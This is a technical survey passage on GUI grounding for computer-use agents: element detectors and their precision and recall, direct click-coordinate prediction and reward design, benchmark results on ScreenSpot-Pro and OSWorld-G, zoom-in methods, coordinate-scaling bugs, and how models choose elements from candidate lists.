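A detector's coverage is its recall over the elements that a task needs. Both measures depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a box. Suppose a mail window has ten elements. With a threshold of 0.30, the detector returns nine boxes, eight of them correct and one around a patch of background. It misses a faint paperclip icon and the small arrow beside Send, whose box was discarded because its confidence was only 0.12. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 recovers the arrow but lets in four more false boxes: a logo, a dividing line, a shadow and a second box around the To field.

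| Threshold | Boxes returned | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9 | 8 | 89% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 14 | 9 | 64% | 90% |

An agent that needs the arrow can choose it only from the second list, which also contains more wrong entries. The paperclip is missing from both lists because the detector never produced a box for it.

Developers settle this trade-off differently. OmniParser V2, as hosted on Replicate (*microsoft/omniparser-v2*), has a default threshold of 0.05, so it keeps even very doubtful boxes. A similar screen parser from Cua has a default of 0.3, and Cua warns that lower values increase false positives. Zhang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each type of element. They also noted that the right choice depends on the user, since people who use a switch to step through a screen one element at a time may prefer a few missing elements to many false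 ones.

Average precision summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, and evaluators often average it across element types. Apple's detector scored 71.3% on this measure, or 75.4% when a box counted as correct if its centre fell on the element. It did best on switches and text and worst on ticked checkboxes, at 27.4%, often mistaking them for icons.

### How accurate current detectors are

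Recent results vary widely with the test. *TargetFinder* (Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built for pointing aids, such as a cursor that selects the nearest button. The team labelled 520 screenshots from Windows, macOS, Ubuntu and the web by hand and kept 52 for testing. *GUI-360°* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors and general-purpose models on Word, Excel and PowerPoint, with Windows accessibility data as the correct answers. Gurbuz and colleagues checked how many of the elements named in ScreenSpot's instructions each detector found. ScreenSpot labels only those elements, so it can't be used to measure how many of a detector's other boxes are false.

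| Test | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 desktop and web screenshots | TargetFinder | 94% | 84% |
| | OmniParser, newer detector | 75% | 65% |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint | OmniParser V2 | 41% | 46% |
| | o3 (general-purpose model) | 16% | 11% |
| ScreenSpot elements on PCs | OmniParser V2 | – | 48% |
| | OmniParser V2, retrained on ScreenParse | – | 54% |
| | RT-DETRv2, trained on ScreenParse | – | 59% |

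TargetFinder's lead is impressive for a model trained on fewer than 500 screenshots. Ben Akouche and colleagues attribute it to careful labels and the inclusion of desktop programs, whereas OmniParser learned only from web pages that nobody seems to have checked by hand. But the comparison somewhat favours TargetFinder, because the test screenshots come from the same collection as its training data and the labels include paragraphs of text, which OmniParser normally leaves to OCR. The researchers turned OCR off because it added so many false boxes.

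People don't completely agree on where the elements are. Three annotators relabelled 15 of the screenshots, and their boxes matched the originals with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.933. TargetFinder scored 0.885. Some of its apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable disagreements about what counts as an element.

The ScreenSpot figures probably understate how often OmniParser gives an agent a usable box. The complete first version, with GPT-4V choosing from the list, got 73% of ScreenSpot's instructions right, which would be very unlikely if half of the targets had no usable box. OCR supplies some boxes that the detector misses, and a click can still land on the target when the box is loose and its IoU is below 0.5.

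The Office results are harder to dismiss. OmniParser V2 found 46.2% of the controls, barely more than the first version's 45.9%. Incomplete or mistaken accessibility data would distort these scores, but Mu and colleagues don't estimate by how much. General-purpose models did far worse when asked to list every control. The best of them, o3, found 11%, and GPT-5 found 8%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

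Accessibility data is also incomplete. Ben Akouche and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which the Windows accessibility interface alone identified 74% of the targets that people clicked. Earlier work on Mac OS X and Linux recovered the boundaries of only about 22%. These figures are too old to compare directly with the newer ones, but they suggest that a detector with a recall of 65% or 84% could do about as well as accessibility data in some programs.

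Another recent approach uses a small vision-language model to write out the whole screen. Gurbuz and colleagues trained ScreenVLM to list each element's type, position and text, and how the elements are nested. It did well on web pages but found only 22% of ScreenSpot's elements on PCs and 7% on phones. Its boxes covered 84% of the target pixels on PCs, so it often marked the right region without separating the individual controls, and an agent can't click reliably on a region that contains several buttons.

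### Missed and misplaced boxes

Detectors miss small controls most often. In the test by Ben Akouche and colleagues, OmniParser's recall fell from 65% for all elements to 48% for the smaller half and 21% for the smallest tenth. TargetFinder's recall dropped from 84% to 30%, partly because its standard model shrinks each screenshot to 640 pixels across. On a display 2,560 pixels wide, the 24-pixel arrow beside Send becomes 6 pixels wide. Deeper in the network, where one position stands for 16 pixels, the arrow covers less than half a position. Larger input images and larger networks both helped a great deal but took longer to run, while extra training on small controls barely helped.

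Crowding makes detection even harder. The Excel screenshots in Mu and colleagues' test averaged about 410 elements, compared with 79 in Word and 64 in PowerPoint. OmniParser V2 found 22% of the Excel elements, 53% of those in Word and 59% of those in PowerPoint. Spreadsheet cells are small and nearly identical, and only thin lines separate them.

Detectors also perform poorly on elements that have no clear edge or that look like something else. *GUIPilot* (2025), a study of mobile app testing, reports that a YOLOv8 detector confused input boxes with buttons and often missed charts, which blended into their surroundings. In *Multi-modal user interface control detection using cross-attention* (2026), a YOLOv5 model that recognised 23 types of element had an F1 score of 0.87 for buttons but only 0.07 for the horizontal axes of charts.

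A detector may draw several boxes around one control. Zhang and colleagues show a weather app in which their detector marked the same umbrella once as an icon and once as a picture. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes and discards the rest. If the overlap threshold is too low, it also removes real controls. A 30 by 30 "clear" button inside a 120 by 36 search field has an overlap (IoU) of 0.21 with the field. At a threshold of 0.1, the default on both Replicate and Cua, ordinary suppression would discard one of them. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for types that look alike, so that a small icon inside a large picture would survive.

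The opposite fault is drawing one box around several things. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the task was to click the link "MORE", but the OCR model could not distinguish links from ordinary text and had put the word in the same box as the text around it. OmniParser clicks the centre of a box, so the click landed on ordinary text.

Unfamiliar designs also lower accuracy. TargetFinder's recall fell from 84% to 67% on older desktop software and to 35% on phone screens. Even among modern desktops, a version trained only on macOS screens found 93% of elements on other macOS screens but 38% on Windows. OmniParser seems to transfer more evenly, perhaps because it was trained on far more pages. In Gurbuz and colleagues' test, V2 found 49% of elements on phones and 48% on PCs.

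A screen's language affects text recognition more than element detection. OmniParser's code on Hugging Face sets both of its OCR engines to English by default. On a Japanese menu, the detector might still find every item while the OCR returned nonsense for their names. Users can change the setting, but they first have to notice that it matters. Zhang and colleagues at Apple excluded screens with much non-English text, so their published results don't cover such screens.

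### What a correct box leaves out

OmniParser can locate an icon correctly but describe it wrongly. When Lu and colleagues asked for "More information" on a screen where three dots opened the relevant menu, OmniParser found the dots but described them as "a loading or buffering indicator", which is what they mean in some programs. The captioning model received only the cropped icon, without the rest of the screen, which would have made the meaning clear. Lu and colleagues suggest training a captioner that takes the whole screen into account.

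The published scores may overstate how reliable the captions are for rarer icons. GPT-4o wrote the training descriptions by guessing each icon's function, so its wrong guesses became training data. The icons also came from ScreenSpot, the benchmark on which Lu and colleagues reported some of their best results. A custom icon in a company's internal software may get a description of its shape or a confident guess about what it does.

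Detectors provide little information about an element's state. OmniParser V2 returns coordinates and descriptions, and neither reliably shows whether a Send button is disabled. The language model may detect that the button is grey if it also receives the screenshot, but some designers use grey for working buttons. Apple's system went further than most. It treated ticked and unticked checkboxes as separate types and identified the selected tab mainly by its colour, which was correct on 90.5% of screens where it found tabs. But Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, left distinguishing enabled from disabled controls to future work. Accessibility data often includes an element's state, and some agents, such as UFO2 on Windows, merge that data with detected boxes.

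As with virtualised lists, the agent has to scroll to reach anything below the edge of the window, then run the detector again each time. Many programs hide their scroll bars, so the agent may not have a clear sign that there is more to find. It also has to open a menu before the detector can find the items inside. The detector does avoid the hidden "ghost" targets that Liu and colleagues found in accessibility trees, because controls that a dialog covers completely don't appear in the picture.

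### The time it takes

Detection adds a delay to every step. Microsoft reports that OmniParser V2 averages 0.6 seconds per screenshot on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 18 seconds over a 30-step task. Most office work can tolerate that, but an ordinary laptop would take longer. TargetFinder takes about 0.2 seconds on a laptop because it uses a smaller network and doesn't write captions. Ben Akouche and colleagues found that its detector alone ran 7.5 to 9 times faster than OmniParser's.

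The screen can also change while the detector is running, so the list of elements may be out of date before the language model receives it. TargetFinder detects these changes by comparing small greyscale copies of the screen up to 30 times a second, and runs the detector again only when enough pixels differ. A harness could make the same quick comparison just before a click, if it ignored harmless changes such as a blinking cursor.

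## Predicting click coordinates directly from the screenshot

A model that predicts coordinates directly doesn't need a list of candidate elements, so it can point at a shape on a canvas or a control that a detector would miss. But it has to pick the position from the whole screen rather than from a set of boxes.

### How a model outputs a position

The model first cuts the screenshot into square patches, which are 28 pixels on a side for Claude. An image encoder converts each patch into a visual token, a list of numbers that summarises its contents. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Coordinates and bounding boxes* uses the example of a 1920 by 1080 screenshot, which Claude's standard-resolution models receive at 1456 by 819 pixels. That makes 52 columns and 30 rows of patches, or 1,560 tokens. An 80 by 30 pixel Send button shrinks to about 61 by 23 pixels, a little over two patches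 wide and less than one patch high.

The language model processes these tokens along with the instruction and writes its answer one token at a time, for example "x=0.125, y=0.23". Some models write fractions like these, and others write pixels or whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 special tokens for positions, so each coordinate takes one token. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, neighbouring values are 3.84 pixels apart, so rounding moves a click by less than 2 pixels.

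Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *GUI-Actor* that writing coordinates as text has three weaknesses. Nothing in the model's design connects the numbers to places in the image, so the model must learn the connection from a great many examples. Training usually accepts only one point as correct, although a click anywhere on the button would work. The model also has to predict a position to the pixel from image patches that each cover hundreds of pixels.

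Their system, GUI-Actor, scores the patches instead. Where the coordinates would go, the model writes a special marker token. It then compares the marker's vector *z* with the vector *z*ᵢ of each patch:

*a*ᵢ = exp(*z* · *z*ᵢ / √*d*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z* · *z*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the vectors, and the scores *a*ᵢ add up to 1 over the whole screen. During training, every patch that the target's bounding box touches counts as correct. If the Send button touches six patches, the ideal score for each is one sixth, so training doesn't penalise the model for pointing at the button's edge. The scores also provide several candidates. A second, smaller model can check up to 20 of them, each marked with a red circle on the screenshot, and accept the first that seems to fit the instruction.

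A patch can be larger than the target, so the highest-scoring patch may not be precise enough for a click. *GUI-JEV* (2026) describes a later model that picks a patch and then one of 64 cells inside it. With 28-pixel patches, each cell would be 3.5 pixels wide. The large commercial models still return coordinates as numbers.

### From labelled boxes to rewards

Each training example consists of a screenshot, an instruction and the bounding box of the correct element. In supervised training, the model learns to output the coordinates of the box's centre, and the loss measures how much probability it gave to each token of those coordinates. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard method.

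The early models differed mainly in where their training examples came from. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced SeeClick together with the ScreenSpot benchmark, and UGround followed later that year. Both models learned largely from web pages, where code supplies the text and position of each element. ByteDance's UI-TARS added human annotations and learned to choose actions as well as positions.

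Web pages contain few examples of dragging a slider or placing a cursor between two letters. To fill this gap, Xie, Deng and colleagues built Jedi, a set of 4 million synthetic examples described in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025). They extracted icons from program files, generated working controls from the code libraries that web developers use, and exported Figma design templates with the designers' own bounding boxes. Language models then described each element's appearance and function. The boxes for some real screenshots came from OmniParser, so Jedi may contain some of that detector's mistakes.

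Reinforcement learning addresses the problem that many points on a button are equally good. The model tries the same example several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the point falls inside the box and 0 if it doesn't. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

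Suppose a hit earns a reward of 1 and a miss earns 0. If two of eight attempts hit the button, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The hits then get an advantage of +1.73 and the misses −0.58, so training makes the successful answers more likely. GTA1, a family of models from 2025, was trained this way. Yuan, Yao and colleagues call it the standard recipe for training grounding models by reinforcement in *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026).

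If all eight attempts miss, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the example. A graded reward can still separate a close miss from a distant one. GUI-G², another model from 2025, used a Gaussian reward, which is highest at the centre of the box and falls away smoothly. In its simplest form, at a distance *r* from the centre, this is:

reward = exp(−*r*² / 2*σ*²)

The width *σ* determines how quickly the reward falls with distance. With *σ* at 40 pixels, a click in blank space 100 pixels from the centre of Send earns 0.04. But a click on the scheduling arrow, 44 pixels to the right of the centre, earns 0.55, almost as much as the 0.57 for a click on the corner of Send. Distance is a poor guide to what a click will do when controls sit side by side. Fitting the curve to the shape of the box can reduce this problem.

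It isn't clear from published scores which reward is better. In tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, GTA1-7B beat GUI-G²-7B on all three benchmarks where they listed scores for both, but the two models differ in more than their rewards.

### ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models point to targets on large, crowded screens. Its screenshots come from operating systems and from programming, creative, engineering, scientific and office software, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB. The largest are 5120 by 2880 pixels, according to *GUI-Libra* (2026). The counts on the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* add up to 1,581 targets, with 977 text and 604 icons. A predicted point is correct if it falls inside the target's box.

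Scores have risen quickly. The table leaves out systems that zoom in before answering. The first four results come from Xie, Deng and colleagues, the GTA1 result comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, and the last two come from Yu and colleagues. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Year | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | 2024 | 1.1% |
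| UGround-V1-7B | 2024 | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 2025 | 38.1% |
| Jedi-7B | 2025 | 39.5% |
| GTA1-7B | 2025 | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 74.8% |
| GroundAnything (4 billion parameters) | 2026 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 93.2% |

GPT-6 Astra's score leaves little room for improvement on this benchmark. Fu and colleagues tested a sibling model, GPT-6.1-Sol, on 100 targets, and it hit 96. GroundAnything's result shows that a model small enough to run on a single graphics card now points about as well as GPT-5.5 did in the spring. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 probably understates its ability a little, because the service the researchers used to run it limited screenshots to 2,000 pixels on the longer side, less than the model accepts.

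Xie, Deng and colleagues object that people rarely work at such extreme resolutions. Their benchmark, OSWorld-G, uses ordinary 720p and 1080p screenshots from agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks, with instructions that are harder to interpret. Some of its 564 examples require the model to match a label or recognise an icon. Others depend on the layout, as in "Close the top notification bar", or require precise cursor placement, such as between the "u" and "c" of "duck". In 54 examples, the target is not on the screen and the model should refuse. Annotators spent about half an hour on each example and tried unclear cases in the real software.

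Jedi-7B scored 54.1% on OSWorld-G in 2025. Among the examples with a target on the screen, it did best at matching text (65.9%) and worst at fine manipulation (46.9%). Some of its failures came more from interpreting the instructions than from locating the target. Its score rose to 63.8% when the researchers rewrote the instructions to describe what to click, for example by replacing "Open the filter function for search settings" with a description of a funnel icon beside the search settings bar.

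Later scores are much higher but not fully comparable, because some evaluators leave out the 54 refusal examples. Leaving them out would raise Jedi-7B's result to about 59%. On the remaining 510 examples, Fu and colleagues measured 81.8% for MiniMax-M3.1 without zooming and 85.3% for GLM-5.3-Flash with zooming. Yu and colleagues report 81.2% for their small model.

Both benchmarks reject some clicks that would have worked. A product's picture and its title often open the same page, but only one of them is inside the target box. Yuan and colleagues carried out models' clicks on two live web applications and compared the results with those of clicking the intended target. About one in five rejected clicks worked on Gitea, a code-sharing site, and about one in three on an online shop. The problem seems to mostly affect web pages. When the researchers judged rejected clicks on ScreenSpot-v2,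 a corrected version of ScreenSpot, 14.4% of those on web screenshots were right, compared with about 1% on desktop and mobile screenshots. Counting these clicks as correct adds 0.2 to 1.8 points to a model's ScreenSpot-v2 score, while new models typically beat the previous best of their size by only about a point.

This flaw also affects training, because the reward uses the same box. But when Yuan and colleagues trained a small model with a reward that credited equivalent clicks, the model did not reliably improve.

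### Small targets on large screens

Shrinking a screenshot makes targets smaller, and any error in the predicted click grows when the harness scales the coordinates back up. For example, reducing a 3840 by 2160 screen to 1280 by 720 divides each side by three, so a square icon 24 pixels wide becomes 8 pixels wide. A click aimed at its centre misses if it is off by more than 4 pixels across or down in the reduced image, which is 12 pixels on the real screen.

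In general, if the harness divides each side by *s*, a target *w* pixels wide tolerates an error of *w* / 2*s* pixels from its centre in the reduced image. For the 24-pixel icon on the 3,840-pixel screen:

| Width of the image sent | Width of the icon | Largest error from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 3840 (no reduction) | 24 pixels | 12 pixels |
| 2560 | 16 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 1920 | 12 pixels | 6 pixels |
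| 1280 | 8 pixels | 4 pixels |

The icon also loses detail. At 8 by 8 pixels, it fills about 8% of a 28-pixel patch, and the encoder has to summarise it in the same token as the rest of the patch. Fu and colleagues found that eight models hit only 7% of targets measuring less than half a patch on a side, compared with about 60% of targets of one patch or more. Target size explains only part of this gap, because the models that shrink screenshots most, and so have the most tiny targets, were also generally weaker.

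How much a screenshot must be shrunk depends on the model. A 3840 by 2160 screenshot has 8.3 million pixels. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), the Claude 4.6 models accept about 1.15 million pixels and Opus 4.7 accepts 3.75 million. Fu and colleagues measured limits of 10.24 million for GPT-5.5 and 30.72 million for GPT-6.1-Sol, so both can receive the screenshot at full size. Google's Gemma-4-31B received about 0.65 million pixels and hit 7.5% of ScreenSpot-Pro's targets.

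A model can miss a small icon even when it receives the screenshot at full resolution. GPT-6.1-Sol missed a 23-pixel icon called "Chip planner" all three times on the original screenshot, but hit it every time when the screenshot was enlarged by half. Enlarging the screenshot added no new information, but it spread the icon over more patches.

Developers who control the software can avoid the problem by making the targets bigger, for instance by raising the browser's zoom level. Anthropic reports that even modest increases improve reliability disproportionately.

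### Zooming in

A harness can also keep the full-resolution screenshot and let the model examine part of it more closely. The model chooses a region, the harness crops and enlarges it, and the model picks a point in the enlarged view. If the crop runs from *x*₀ to *x*₁ on the screen and the model receives it at width *W*, a point at *u* in the crop corresponds to this position on the screen:

*x* = *x*₀ + *u* × (*x*₁ − *x*₀) / *W*

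The vertical position works the same way. If a crop covers 2400 to 3040 across the screen and 600 to 960 down, and the model sees it at 1280 by 720, the 24-pixel icon appears 48 pixels wide. The model can then miss the icon's center by 24 pixels instead of 4 and still hit the icon. If the model clicks (700, 300) in the crop, the harness clicks (2750, 750) on the screen.

Fu and colleagues built GUI-Lens on this principle. The model may crop several times, and it checks each proposed crop and the final click against the instruction. If it rejects a proposal, it returns to the full screen. It also receives text and boxes from a text recogniser and a detector, as hints it can ignore. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Lens raised GPT-5.5's score from 74.8% to 87.9%, Claude Opus 4.7's from 57.4% to 82.3%, and Gemma-4-31B's from 7.5% to 69.5%.

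Most of these gains came from the cropping. On a sample of 300 examples, removing cropping lowered GPT-5.5's score by 10.4 points, while removing the hints lowered it by 1.0 and removing the checks by 1.7. The hints mattered more for a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which lost 14.0 points without them.

Many methods zoom in around the model's first guess, so if that guess is far off, the crop doesn't contain the target. ZoomClick, a method of this kind, improved three models on ScreenSpot-Pro but made all three worse on OSWorld-G, where GLM-5.3-Flash fell from 68.0% to 43.5%. A crop can also remove the context that identifies the target, such as which of two drafts a Send button belongs to. Hou and Xu (2026) point out in *PreView* that an enlarged view may show a control clearly but still leave the model unsure whether it is the one the instruction refers to.

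Several methods address this problem by combining views. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) relies on the finding that a model can often describe what it needs to look at even when its coordinates are wrong. Its method, SPARK, uses those descriptions to choose the crops, then takes a weighted vote among the answers. Without further training, it raised three models' ScreenSpot-Pro scores by 13.9 to 25.2 points. ReClick, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, compares answers from the full screenshot and three crops, and raised their own model's score from 66.0% to 72.4%.

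The benefit disappears when a model already points well. On Fu and colleagues' sample of 100 targets, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 96% directly and 95% with GUI-Lens. A one-point difference isn't meaningful on 100 examples, but in three cases the model chose correctly on the full screen and then switched to something similar, such as a file instead of its copy, after seeing the enlarged crop.

Zooming takes extra time, though not always much. With GPT-5.5, a version of GUI-Lens that made at most two crops and no checks gained about 10 points and took 27% longer. Anthropic offers a zoom tool for dense interfaces, but found no consistent gain from cutting screenshots into fixed tiles or drawing a coordinate grid over them.

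### Right answer, wrong coordinates

A click can miss even when the model picks the right place in its image, because the harness may treat the coordinates as belonging to the wrong system. The same spot has different coordinates in the full screenshot, in the reduced image and on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On many Macs, it also has different coordinates in screen points, the units macOS uses to position the mouse. A display 1,512 points wide may produce a screenshot 3,024 pixels wide. The point (1200, 800) is then at (2400, 1600) in the screenshot, and a harness that doesn't halve those numbers will try to click beyond the right edge of the screen.

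Such mistakes are hard to notice when the model's provider shrinks an image without reporting it. *WebFovea* (2026) describes a web agent that sent 1920 by 1080 screenshots to a model whose coordinates matched an image of about 1440 by 810. The model's answer of (284, 396) was correct for the smaller image, but the harness clicked that point on the full-size page and missed. Multiplying both numbers by 4/3 gave (379, 528), which hit the target. The developers fixed the problem by shrinking each screenshot themselves, so they always knew the ratio.

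Guessing the scaling ratio is risky. Claude's standard models limit both the longest side of an image, to 1,568 pixels, and the number of visual tokens. A developer who knows only the first limit would expect a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to be resized to 1568 by 882, when it is actually resized to 1456 by 819. A click meant for a button 1,800 pixels from the left of the screen would then land 129 pixels too far to the left. The error grows with distance from the top-left corner, so clicks near that corner would land very close to their targets.

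Coordinates can be ambiguous. *OpenGCUA* (2026) documents a harness that takes coordinates from 0 to 1,000. If either number is above 1,000, it treats both as pixels, and if neither is above 1, it treats them as fractions of the screen. An agent that requests a click at (1, 1), meaning the top-left corner, therefore clicks the bottom-right corner and gets no error message. The output format can also affect accuracy. When Fu and colleagues asked for the same clicks as pixels, fractions, values up to 1,000 and arguments to a tool, a single model's accuracy could vary by 30 to 50 points between formats.

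These scaling errors can also distort benchmarks. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) had to rescale about 1,500 of GPT-5's 1,581 answers on ScreenSpot-Pro, and 1,297 of Claude Sonnet's, because the providers had shrunk the images. Without the correction, it would have counted many correct answers as misses.

Developers can prevent most of this by choosing one coordinate system and converting everything to it. Tactile, a macOS tool, uses screen points throughout for this reason (*Tactile*, 2026). Anthropic now rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use tools instead of silently shrinking them, so the developer gets an error message rather than a stray click.

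### Near misses and wrong elements

Even when the coordinates are handled correctly, a model may identify the right element but click slightly outside it, or click squarely on the wrong one. A near miss on blank background often does nothing, and the agent can try again, but clicking "Pay now" instead of "Review details" may be impossible to undo.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues examined where wrong clicks land. They ran ten models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five sets of screenshots and used OmniParser to find the elements. Depending on the set, about 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks hit some other element, compared with 23% to 39% for random clicks. In 55% to 79% of the examples that at least two models got wrong, two or more models chose the same wrong element.

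Some of these clicks may still have been imprecise, because a click that just misses one button on a crowded toolbar hits the next. The researchers therefore separated nearby clicks from distant ones, which fell outside a rectangle centred on the target and three times its width and height. For a 24-pixel icon, a distant click is more than 36 pixels from the centre horizontally or vertically. Distant clicks on other elements were the largest group of errors for every model, which suggests that choosing the wrong element was a bigger problem than imprecision. The study did not include the leading models of late 2026, whose errors may differ.

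Distance alone cannot reliably distinguish the two kinds of error. *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of medical software, counts a wrong click as a near miss if it lands within about 3% of the screen's diagonal from the target's centre. On a 1920 by 1080 screen that is about 66 pixels, so a click on the scheduling arrow could count as a near miss for Send.

A model's written reasoning can help show whether it chose the wrong element or chose the right one but gave the wrong coordinates. In an example from *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a model correctly described "Notifications" as the entry between "Privacy and data" and "Security and logins", then gave coordinates that didn't match its description. If it had described the wrong entry and clicked that entry accurately, a sharper image would probably not have helped.

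Zooming helps most with near misses, while a more specific instruction, such as "the blue Submit button at the bottom right", helps with lookalikes. Training can also help with lookalikes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collected 4,292 examples of wrong elements that models had clicked, and trained Qwen3-VL-8B to prefer the right element to the wrong one. Its score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 54.7% to 66.0%. Ordinary training on the same amount of randomly chosen data raised it to 59.9%, so a little over half of the gain came from the new method and its choice of examples.

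The training did not quite have the intended effect. Clicks on wrong elements fell only from 33.8% to 30.3% of all answers, while clicks on the background fell from about 11.5% to 3.7%. The training seems to have improved the model's ability to land on an element more than its ability to choose the right one.

### What the coordinates don't include

Because the model doesn't need a list of elements, it can click targets that a detector probably wouldn't have boxed, such as a spreadsheet cell, a slider handle or the space between two letters. But it outputs only a pair of coordinates, so the harness has no element name to check and can't tell from the output whether a button is disabled.

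There may also be no element at the predicted point. A model choosing from a list can answer that no entry fits, but a model trained to give coordinates tends to give them whether or not the target exists. Xie, Deng and colleagues tried to correct this with more than 2.6 million examples in which the instruction was unrelated to the screenshot, but their model, Jedi-7B, still refused in only four of OSWorld-G's 54 impossible cases. UI-TARS-72B never refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, refused in 21 cases, although it was worse than either at pointing. Newer models may be better at refusing, but evaluations that leave out the refusal examples don't measure this.

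Sometimes the screenshot doesn't include the target. Browsers draw the options of some drop-down menus outside the page, so a screenshot of the page alone doesn't show them. *WebFovea* describes a task in which the model opened such a menu, received a screenshot without the options, and clicked again. It did this nine times before giving up.

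## How the language model picks one element from a list

A model that chooses from a candidate list answers with a reference, a letter or a number. The harness then looks up the element and operates it, so the model doesn't have to work out where to click. If the model chooses the wrong entry, the harness will click the centre of the wrong element. Selection accuracy measures how often the model picks the right element when that element is in the list.

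### One page, two Delete buttons

Suppose a file-sharing page lists two files, each with its own Delete button, and the instruction is "Delete the draft budget". An accessibility tree that keeps its nesting might give the model this text:

```
row "Budget draft.xlsx"
  button "Delete" [ref=e7]
row "Budget final.xlsx"
  button "Delete" [ref=e9]
```

The buttons share a name, but the indentation shows which row each one belongs to, so the model can output "click e7". A filter that keeps only interactive elements would drop the rows and leave two lines that differ only in their references. A detector's list is usually flat, so the model has to compare positions to find the button level with the words "Budget draft.xlsx".

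Some harnesses turn the candidates into a multiple-choice question:

```
A. button "Delete"
B. button "Delete"
C. None of these
```

The model can only guess between A and B. Adding a plain screenshot doesn't help much, because nothing connects the letter A to a place in the picture. The harness would have to describe each option in more detail, such as "Delete, in the row for Budget draft.xlsx".

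In set-of-mark prompting, the harness draws a box around each button and puts a number next to it, say 7 and 9 for two Delete buttons in a file list. The model can then see that 7 is on the draft's row, even if the page's code never connects the button to the file name. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023), which introduced the technique, stresses that marks should be "speakable", meaning that a language model can easily put them in its answer. But the model has to read small numbers and match each one to the right box. If the harness prints each number below its button, the 7 may almost touch the lower Delete button, and the model may match it to that button instead.

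### The shortlist and its ceiling

Early research on web agents measured this choice separately from the rest of the task. In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, with a record of how people completed each one. The pages averaged 1,135 elements, too many to give a large language model at a reasonable cost. Their agent, MindAct, first used simple rules to cut each page to about 580 elements. A small language model with 86 million parameters then scored each remaining element against the task and the previous actions, and kept the best 50.

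A larger model chose among these 50 elements by answering multiple-choice questions, each with up to five elements and a "None" option. The elements it chose went into new groups until one was left or the model had rejected them all, so a single click took at least ten questions. On new tasks, the smallest version of the language model Flan-T5 in the study picked the right element 43.6% of the time this way, but only 20.2% when it had to write out the element.

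The shortlist also limited the larger model's accuracy, because the model could not choose an element that was missing from it. The shortlist contained the right element in 88.9% of cases for new tasks on familiar websites, 85.3% for new websites and 85.7% for new subject areas. The rules that shortened the page also removed the target about 5% of the time in the training data.

The best version of MindAct chose the right element in 55.1% of steps on familiar websites and about 42% elsewhere, well below the ceiling set by the shortlist's coverage. Dividing these figures by that coverage gives a selection accuracy of roughly 62% and 49%, so wrong choices caused more errors than missing candidates did. GPT-4 reached 36% to 42% without special training, but Deng and colleagues gave it only ten candidates to save money, which lowered the highest score it could reach. GPT-3.5 scored about 20%,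 partly because it chose "None" too often. Its output tended to say that the task couldn't be finished on the current page, which was often true because most tasks ran over several pages.

### From a described action to an element

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) separated planning from selection more cleanly in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. Their agent, SeeAct, gave a screenshot to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. The model described the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a rental site. The researchers then tried several ways of using that description to pick an element.

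The model could write the element's exact text and type, which a program then looked up in the page. It could answer multiple-choice questions about 50 elements from MindAct's shortlist, in groups of 17. Or it could choose a number from a screenshot where the harness had labeled shortlisted elements. For comparison, a person read each of the model's descriptions and picked the element it evidently meant. The table shows the share of steps with both the right element and operation, on 30 tasks per column.

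| Method of finding the element | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by text and type | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Numbers on the screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Multiple choice in text | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Human choice | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

Searching by text failed because many elements have no text or take their label from a neighbouring element. Multiple choice was the best automatic method but still scored 20 to 32 points below the person. Some of this gap comes from elements missing from the shortlist, because the person could pick any element on the page. If the shortlist covered these tasks as well as it covered Mind2Web as a whole, and the steps it missed were no harder than the others, missing elements would account for perhaps 7 to 10 points and poor selection for most of the rest.

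Zheng and colleagues also ran 90 tasks on live websites. SeeAct completed 37.8% of them with multiple choice and 51.1% with a person choosing the elements. The gap is smaller than in the table, probably because an agent on a live site can correct a mistake or take another route. Almost half of the tasks failed even when a person chose the elements, so GPT-4V's planning was also a serious obstacle.

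### What later models changed

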